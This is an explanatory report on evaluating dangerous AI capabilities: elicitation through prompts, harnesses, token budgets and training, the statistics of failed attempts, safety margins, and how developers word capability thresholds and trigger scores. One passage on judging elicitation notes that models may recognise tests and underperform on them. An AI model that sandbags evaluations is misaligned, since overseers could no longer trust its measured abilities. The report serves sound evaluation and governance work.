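In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. A newer snapshot of the model was later the first to complete both of AISI's ranges.

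A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or refused. A model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some favourable set of conditions. Finding one such set is therefore enough to show that the capability exists, but showing that it is absent requires ruling out every set that someone might reasonably try. Grey and Segerie conclude that evaluations can confirm a capability but can't definitively prove that it is absent.

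A model's failure at a task is evidence that it lacks the capability, and that evidence is stronger when evaluators have tried hard to get the model to succeed. This effort is called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the improvement elicitation can bring to the effect of training a model with 5 to 20 times as much computation.

### Prompts, tools and the harness

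The easiest part of elicitation to change is the prompt's instructions on how to work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on τ-bench, where a model deals with a simulated customer. Each model attempted the same 15 retail tasks with each of four prompting strategies. GPT-4o solved ten tasks with its best strategy and six with its worst, a gap of 27 percentage points. All three models did worst with "react", a standard technique in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. With so few tasks, chance alone could move a score by about 13 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

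Elicitation can also inflate a score. One of the four strategies gives the model worked examples, and other researchers reported that the examples for τ-bench's airline tasks overlap with the test.

Changes to the harness can have larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results for models run with different harnesses but the same weights. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. GPT-5 scored 46% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 12% with another. Removing tools can also help. In one company's tests, success rose from 80% to 100% when it cut the number of tools from 15 to two. Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice between leading models.

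*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects. It ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses, one of which offered only a command line. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the model explained 2.7%. The variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25, so these shares correspond to typical differences in success rate of at most about 3 percentage points between harnesses and 8 between models. The harness had more effect on token use. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

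The two findings are compatible if the harnesses in the second study were all suitable, because an unsuitable harness can hide an ability but switching between suitable ones may change little. GPT-5 scored 12% with a general-purpose harness and 46% with one for software engineering.

Testing a model in a second harness can be worthwhile even if its score stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Suppose a model solves tasks 1 to 50 of 100 in one harness and tasks 26 to 75 in another. It scores 50% in both, but someone who uses both harnesses can solve 75 tasks.

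A model that appears to lack an ability can also show it fully when its settings change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

### Attempts and computing budget

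An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or acts, and evaluators usually cap the number to control costs. A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model was one step from finishing the task. A curve showing the share of runs that succeed within each token budget is more informative than a single score.

On cyber tasks, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If *S*(*B*) is the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens, and *g* is the gain per doubling, then

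*S*(*B*) = *S*(*B*₀) + *g* log₂(*B*/*B*₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so *g*, the average gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points.

| Token budget | Success rate on this curve |
|---|---|
| 1 million | About 0% |
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
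| 50 million | 30% |

An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would see almost no successes and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. Success rates must eventually level off because they can't exceed 100%, but models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A low token limit first hides a model's ability to complete the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model used a budget below 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon also grew about 60% faster from one model to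 the next at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

Results vary in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared typical published inference budgets with larger ones on five benchmarks and averaged the gains over six models. The last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
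|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Larger budgets produced small gains on both TerminalBench and HealthBench, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget rose by only about a third, and the scores of all six models were still climbing at the end. The HealthBench budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect. A score that is still rising as the budget grows is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though a different harness might still raise the score.

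*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also found that a substantially larger token budget barely improved one model's success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Older models gained less from extra tokens in the institute's tests too, so evaluators have to check how the success rate changes with the token budget for each new model.

Models also do better when they can submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback on whether the answers were right and 25.2 points with it. The relevant figure depends on how easily an attacker could check the results.

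Splitting a fixed budget into ten separate runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did better with one long run.

Many attackers can afford these budgets. A run at the institute's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. If a model succeeded in 5% of such runs, each success would cost about $200.

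### Further training and versions without refusals

Further training can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out. In the algebra experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, a model trained on one-step problems could then solve over a fifth of the longer problems it had previously failed in all 128 attempts. An evaluator who tested only the original model would have had good statistical grounds to conclude that it could not solve those problems.

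Whether such a result should count depends on who could do the training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can train the model too. If customers can use the model only through the developer's service, prompts and tools are a larger concern than training.

Failures caused by refusals are easier to fix. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) classes them as spurious because a little further training would probably remove them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers to separate refusals from limits on ability when they compare models. Developers can do this by testing a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. This version will score higher if the ordinary model refused tasks it could have done.

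### What zero successes show

Suppose a model fails every one of *n* independent attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. The approximation is good unless *n* is small.

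| Attempts without a success | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Sixty straight failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator needs to make many more attempts than a persistent attacker will for a lack of successes to be reassuring.

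To show that an attacker with *N* attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator must establish that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.105/*N*. This takes about 3*N*/0.105, or 28*N*, attempts without a success. For an attacker who tries 100 times, that is about 2,800 attempts at a single task, which would cost $28,000 at $10 each.

Refusals don't count as attempts when estimating how often a model succeeds if it tries. If a model refused 45 of 60 requests and failed the other 15, the upper bound on that success rate is 18%, compared with 4.9% if it had tried and failed all 60.

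The bound also applies only to the tasks tested, so 60 failed attempts at one task don't limit how often the model might succeed at another. One attempt at each of 60 randomly chosen tasks gives a bound only on the average success rate for tasks of that kind, and the model may still always solve a few of them. If a model that fails a task once tends to keep failing it, five attempts at each of 12 tasks may provide little more evidence than one attempt at each, and in the worst case the bound is 22%.

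The bound also does not apply to other methods of elicitation. One of METR's examples of a bug is agent software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. A model could fail such a test a million times, for an upper bound of 0.0003%, and still succeed once someone fixed the bug. The formula accounts for chance but not for a mistake that affects every attempt. Similarly, the bound from the 128 failures before training in the algebra experiment did not apply to the model after training.

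### Judging whether the elicitation was good enough

Evaluators cannot try every prompt and tool, so they need evidence that further searching would find little. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify their assumption that elicitation was adequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that seven of twelve companies' safety policies included at least a general commitment to full elicitation.

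One check is to read the failed runs and sort them by cause. METR's guidelines use three categories:

- A **spurious failure** has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. The model might refuse, or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left.
- A **real failure** has no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- A **trade-off** has a fix that would cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it checks less, it may make mistakes on other tasks.

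METR recommends that evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks, improving the harness and training the model until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. They then run the real test. They count real failures as failures, but if a failure is spurious, they fix it and rerun the task or count the task as a success. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it made them.

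Failed runs can show what to change next. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly all the failed runs in the institute's experiment ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, so more tokens were unlikely to help. On TerminalBench, over a third of the failed runs had used up their tokens. Failures can also have causes outside the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave models a different version of a program from the one the marking software used, which spoiled 13 attempts.

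The pattern of scores can also suggest that something other than a model's ability is affecting its results, for example if it fails many easy tasks, or scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six runs of the same task.

Training the model on related tasks provides a second check. If a little training raises the score sharply, the original score understated what the model could readily do, while a score that barely changes after a lot of training makes a real limit more likely. Evaluators have to keep the test tasks out of the training. A much higher score on the training tasks than on the test suggests that the model has learned those particular tasks instead of the general skill.

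A third check is whether another team can get a higher score from the same model. Zhang and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a public harness and 72% to 75% with xAI's own. Anyone relying on the lower figure would have underestimated the model by at least 13 points. Similar scores from two teams working separately are some evidence that neither missed an easy improvement, though both may have overlooked the same one.

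Outside teams need enough time for elicitation. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, small changes to the harness brought large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities in the time it had.

Models can also recognise some tests and may underperform on them, so a claim that a capability is absent must rest partly on evidence that the model didn't underperform. Repeating the same test doesn't provide that evidence, because the model may underperform every time.

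### A margin for later improvements

Even a thorough evaluation only describes what people could do with the model at the time. Even if the developer doesn't change the model after release, users may build better harnesses, find better prompts and train it further. Developers therefore add a safety margin by responding to test results some way below the level that would worry them. METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is large enough, and suggests later measuring what people achieve with the model to see whether the projection behind the margin was right.

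The institute's time horizons give an idea of how large a margin might have to be. A developer that tested a leading model with 2.5 million tokens would have measured a horizon of about 2 hours. If tokens then became 20 times cheaper, a user could buy 50 million for the same money and the horizon would be about 14 hours, so the developer would have needed a sevenfold margin to cover the fall in price alone.

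Under an early version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its warning tests were supposed to leave a margin large enough to cover progress between tests. But if good elicitation can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training computation, poor elicitation alone could use up a sixfold margin without the developer training a new model.

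The right margin also depends on whether the developer can respond later. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the tests when a better harness appears and tighten its safeguards, but once it has published the weights, the margin has to cover every improvement anyone will make.

There is no standard way to calculate such a margin, but METR has outlined research that could help developers choose one. A wide margin makes a developer more likely to restrict a model that could never have done the harm. A developer that can't show its model is far enough below a threshold may still apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

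## Capability thresholds and the difficulty of defining them

Evaluators can judge whether a model is safely below a threshold only if somebody has decided where the threshold is. Developers usually commit to an action if a model crosses it. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company built its original 2023 safety policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in the science needed to make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. Such a commitment is of little use unless people can agree on whether a model has exceeded that level.

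### Compute, capability and risk

Regulators and developers can draw the line at an amount of training computation, a level of ability, or an amount of risk.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold based on computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Computation is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and the result by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would be just under the threshold with 15 trillion training tokens, at about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and just over it with 17 trillion.

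The amount of computation used to train a model does not show whether the model can help anyone build a weapon. Developers also learn to train more efficiently, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model as capable as one that required 10²⁵ at the start, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss it.

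A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. This is closest to what people care about, because it takes account of safeguards and the number of attackers, but both are hard to measure. Suppose a gang with a model has a 9.9% chance of holding a hospital's files to ransom, as in the earlier example, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected damage in a year is about $2 million if two gangs try, $20 million if 20 try and $200 million if 200 try. An evaluator cannot find out how many will try by testing the model. For an engineered pandemic, there are hardly any past cases from which to estimate the number of attempts.

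Capability thresholds are a compromise between risk thresholds and computation thresholds. Evaluators can test a model's abilities before release, which they can't do with the harm it would cause, and abilities are a better guide to that harm than the amount of computation used in training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. A capability threshold is therefore a substitute for a risk threshold, and it is only as good as the threat model behind it. Computation is a cruder substitute, but it works well enough for deciding which models need testing.

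### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed setting thresholds in a different quantity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Its logarithm is the loss described earlier, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main evaluation dataset, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company has now reached a value below 0.8.

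Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative after today's benchmarks have saturated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing AI development but considers it much better than computation alone because it also reflects gains in training efficiency.

But this number does not predict particular dangers well. Pachocki himself writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which values. A developer that saw it fall towards 0.8 would not have known from this that its models were about to become very good at cyberattacks.

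Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists other limits that Pachocki accepts. Like other measures of loss, perplexity can't be compared directly between developers. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. If it is 0.7, a fall from 0.8 to 0.75 covers half the remaining distance, but if it is 0.3, the same fall covers only a tenth.

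These limits make perplexity a better replacement for computation thresholds than for capability thresholds. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its statement from the end of November, *People must remain in control of the future*, recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations. The company would let developers cross the first agreed line if they could show that people can still monitor what the models do.

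### How developers word their thresholds

The table paraphrases five thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google's framework. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
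| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
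| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI won't release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For models that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections, including filters for dangerous requests, on models past CB-1 and extend them to more kinds of use at CB-2.

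These wordings are still changing. Anthropic's date from July 2026 and Google's from April. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company thinks the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement by the end of November, and it was still using the Critical label that month for GPT-6 Cyber.

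Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the main systemic risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's models reached Critical, the highest level on its scale, in cybersecurity in September 2026, so the company would seem to need a further level there to satisfy the Code. None of the five thresholds in the table contains a number, which also makes it hard to call them measurable.

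### "Significantly" and "novice"

To apply CB-1, an evaluator has to know what "significantly help" means. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI models did better at growing cells than those without, which could count as significant help. But slightly fewer of them finished all three core tasks, so one could also conclude that the models didn't help significantly. The word is also confusing because statisticians call a difference significant when chance would rarely produce it, even if it is too small to matter.

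Replacing the word "significant" with a number isn't simple. Suppose a developer counts help as significant if it doubles the chance of success. A model that raises the chance from 1% to 2% then meets the threshold, but one that raises it from 40% to 70% doesn't, although the second adds thirty times as many successes. A threshold of ten percentage points would reverse both results.

The term "novice" is equally vague. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses it to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Anthropic gives a science or engineering degree as an example. A second-year student who has never used a pipette and a graduate who has spent two summers in a virology laboratory might both count as novices, but a model that is useless to one could give the other decisive help.

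Under a literal reading of Google's wording, a model causes "additional expected harm" if it makes a disaster even slightly more likely. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by one in a million, the additional expected harm would be 0.01 deaths a year. Google presumably means more than that, since it also requires "sufficient uplift", but it doesn't say how much is sufficient.

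Developers can reduce the vagueness with examples, and Anthropic has done this for CB-2. The threshold concerns a "well-resourced team", which a footnote describes as having millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model would replace an expert who is "one of a small number", and another footnote suggests that this number is in the hundreds. The weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 did. An evaluator can design an exercise around a team described in this much detail.

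But clarifying a threshold can also change which models meet it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares the current wording with the wording Anthropic replaced in May 2026, which concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, which may fairly describe its intention. Even so, a model that made such a team twice as fast might have met the old wording, and it would meet the new one only if it could also do the work of a world-leading specialist.

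Some vagueness is deliberate. If a developer sets an exact threshold years ahead and it turns out to be wrong, the developer must either follow a bad rule or break its promise. A sensible compromise is to keep the policy's wording general and publish, before each round of tests, the result that would count as "significant". Outsiders could then see whether the developer changed that standard after seeing the scores.

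### A baseline that stays in 2023

Whether a model helps depends on what people would use without it. CB-2 refers to what a team would "otherwise" need, and Anthropic suggests imagining a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's baseline for its biology threshold is the tools available in 2021.

A fixed baseline prevents the risk creep described earlier, but it becomes harder to use over time. An uplift trial needs a control group without the model, but ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers, and volunteers may have learned a good deal from chatbots before the trial starts. If newer AI helps the control group, the trial will underestimate the uplift over 2023. Eventually, every leading model may exceed the threshold by so much that the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which models need the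 most protection.

A baseline that moves with other companies' models avoids both problems, but it can produce a very different result. In the ransom example, the new model added nine points to the gang's chance of success compared with having no model, but only two compared with a model already available. A developer that acts on increases of five points or more would act only if it used the fixed baseline.

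All three companies use a fixed baseline for at least some of their thresholds but allow comparisons with competitors later in the process. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies heavily on such a comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision.

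This is a reasonable way to use both baselines, but it works only if companies publish both answers. A developer that reported only the two-point increase would not disclose that the gang's chances are now 11 times what they would be without a model.

### One line through many abilities

To meet CB-2, a model must help with "end-to-end agent design and deployment", where the agent is the chemical or biological substance. The policy lists several parts of this work, including designing the agent, checking that it works, turning it into a usable form and spreading it. A model could be excellent at designing agents and poor at the other parts.

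The wording of a threshold determines whether a model needs all of these abilities or only one. "End-to-end" suggests that it needs all of them, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds join two abilities with "or", so one is enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has reached the required level in each of two abilities, and that the two chances are independent. There is then a 4% chance that it has crossed a threshold requiring both abilities, and a 36% chance that it has crossed one requiring either. The gap is smaller in practice because a model that is strong in one ability is often strong in the other.

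An "and" threshold can also be too reassuring. A well-funded team may already have an engineer who knows how to spread a substance. A model that does the other three parts would then give the team everything else it needs, without meeting the threshold.

These abilities need not increase sharply at the threshold a developer sets. When Anthropic revised its policy in March 2025, it observed that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Two models on either side of a threshold may differ by less than any test can detect, yet the one above it gets much stricter safeguards.

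An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if people can measure which side of it they are on, and if being slightly wrong doesn't matter much. Nothing special happens to a car between 50 and 51 kilometres an hour, but drivers and police still need a speed limit. AI evaluators have no tool that measures a model's capabilities as well as a speedometer measures speed.

Developers can meet the second condition by adding levels, so that each one brings a smaller change in safeguards. Google did this in April 2026 when it introduced "tracked capability levels" below some of its critical capability levels. Its tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe, and Google applies proportionate safeguards. But every new level needs a definition, and this one depends on the difference between "significant" and "severe"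 harm.

A developer may also find that it drew the line in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards if a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation. It explained that it had wanted to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the ability, at the level first chosen, required the stronger safeguards. The correction may well have been right. But a company that relaxes a threshold as its models get closer to it will find it difficult to convince outsiders that the evidence was the only reason. (Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since its rewrite of February 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.)

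### Tests that saturate too early

OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on many well-protected systems. Developers have often tested cyber ability with capture-the-flag puzzles, which are much easier than such attacks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

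Item response theory gives a rough idea of how quickly scores on a test like this approach the maximum. On its scale, the rise from 27% to 76% is a gain of about 2.1 units of ability. Another gain of the same size would raise the score to about 96%, and a third such gain would raise it to 99.6%, an increase of only three or four points.

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model is below a much higher threshold, since a model that can't solve puzzles is unlikely to break into well-defended networks. A high score is only weak evidence that the model is above that threshold. Once a model scores near the maximum, the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, but still has no good evidence that it is dangerous. OpenAI responded in late 2025 by planning as though each new model might reach its High capability threshold.

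Developers can use harder tests, which help for a while, or they can stop tying the threshold to particular tests. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its requirement to specify evaluations in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold requires, and that the most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In its 2026 policy, the company went further and said it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

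This lets evaluators bring in a better test as soon as they have one. For example, they could have a model search real software for unknown flaws once it has solved all the puzzles. But outsiders can no longer check a published score against a published limit, and a company could look at the results first and then choose the tests on which its model looks weakest.

Independent reviewers could guard against that. Anthropic says it wants outside experts to review its risk reports, which set out the company's case, but its policy requires a review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require one. A model that had crossed only CB-2 would not automatically get a review.

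### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Google will release a model that has passed a critical capability level if its safeguards reduce the risk to "an acceptable level". Evaluators can help estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on what is acceptable. Two people can agree that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster and still disagree about whether to release it, because they value its benefits differently.

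Value judgements also affect the choice of safeguards. Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for models that reach its cyber threshold. It reasons that automated defences could limit the damage from a stolen model, and that the "costs to innovation" of stronger security are probably not justified. Researchers could test the prediction about automated defences, but experiments can't settle how much research should be slowed to protect potential victims of an attack.

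At present, companies mostly make these judgements themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Trust. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to explain and justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable, but companies still propose the criteria.

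One reason to leave the decision with developers is that they know their models best and can act within days. But they earn money when they release a model, while most of the people an attack would harm have no say. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI has said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but leaves open how society would do so.

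Governments could set the acceptable level of risk and leave evaluators to estimate whether a model exceeds it, as regulators do for some other dangerous technologies. Officials whom voters can remove would then make the value judgement. However, evaluators can't yet estimate the risk reliably, which is why developers use capability thresholds.

### From a threshold to a trigger score

Evaluators can't measure "significantly help" directly, so they need a trigger score, a test result that signals that a model may have reached the threshold. Google calls its version an "alert threshold" and sets it slightly below each critical capability level to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Alert thresholds can also be based on expert opinion and other information besides test scores.

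To turn a threshold into a test score, evaluators use a threat model to identify the step that would stop an attacker, and choose a safe test of that step. Experts estimate what score would mean that a model can give the help described in the threshold, and the evaluators then subtract a safety margin from that score.

The numbers below are invented, and they assume a test of laboratory troubleshooting with 400 questions.

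| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts expect a model to give dangerous help at | 80% |
| Subtract 10 points for better prompts and tools | 70% |
| Subtract 12 points for six months of progress at 2 points a month | 58% |
| Subtract 5 points for sampling error | 53% |

A model that scores 53% would therefore trigger a closer look. If progress doubled to 4 points a month, the evaluators would have to lower the trigger to 41% or test every three months instead of every six. Google says it may do either if models improve too fast for its margin.

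The 80% cut-off is the least well supported number in the table, because evaluators have no record of which models led to biological attacks to check it against. Doctors can check a cut-off for blood pressure by counting how many patients above and below it later have strokes. The nearest substitute for evaluators is an uplift trial, and the largest one found that models which did well on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help. For now, such cut-offs are largely expert judgement. A score of 0.80 on Anthropic's long virology tasks, for example, is notable but doesn't prove that a model has crossed CB-1 or CB-2.

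The size of the buffer needed below a threshold is also uncertain. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It now informally estimates how much its models will improve with further training and research.

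A model that reaches Google's alert threshold may still be well below the critical level. Google then assesses it more closely, with outside experts if necessary. It may strengthen safeguards or, if the model is found to be far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable, change the alert threshold. Changing the threshold to correct a bad guess is sensible, but a company could also raise it because it was inconvenient, so the company should publish its reason along with the new number.

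### When to act on an uncertain result

Evaluators can use a trigger score to estimate how likely it is that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but not to establish whether it has. Suppose they think, before testing, that a model has a 10% chance of having crossed. The test gives a warning for 90% of models that have crossed and for 20% of models that haven't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have crossed, and the test would give a warning for 90 of them and for 180 of the other 900. A warning would therefore mean a 33% chance (90 out of 270) that the model had crossed. Without a warning, the chance would fall to 1.4% (10 out of 730).

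Whether 33% is enough to justify stronger safeguards depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed, *F* the cost of a false alarm (adding safeguards that it didn't need) and *M* the cost of a miss (leaving out safeguards that it did need). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when

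*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

With a cut-off of 5%, the developer in the example should act on a warning even though two out of three such warnings are false. At probabilities just above 5%, the safeguards it adds would be unnecessary about 19 times out of 20. Frequent false alarms therefore don't show that the rule has failed.

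Developers sometimes explain a precaution by saying they "cannot rule out" a capability, as OpenAI did about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026). A developer's decision rule can justify acting on that conclusion, but the phrase could mean a probability of 1% or 40%, so anyone who wants to check the decision needs the developer's estimate of the probability.

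The rule assumes that the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half of the harm, *M* in the formula should be halved, which raises the cut-off from 5% to 1/(1 + 9.5), or about 9.5%. Weak safeguards are less worth imposing in a doubtful case, though the developer also has a good reason to improve them.

### Why people disagree about the costs

Some of the losses from a false alarm are easy to measure. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computation they need. A developer may also lose sales, and its filters may block vaccine researchers or people trying to secure their own networks, whose losses are harder to measure.

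The effect on competition is more controversial. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. On this view, a false alarm can harm the public as well as the company's profits, so the developer should wait for stronger evidence before pausing. The argument may be correct in some cases, but any company can use it, including those that others consider careless.

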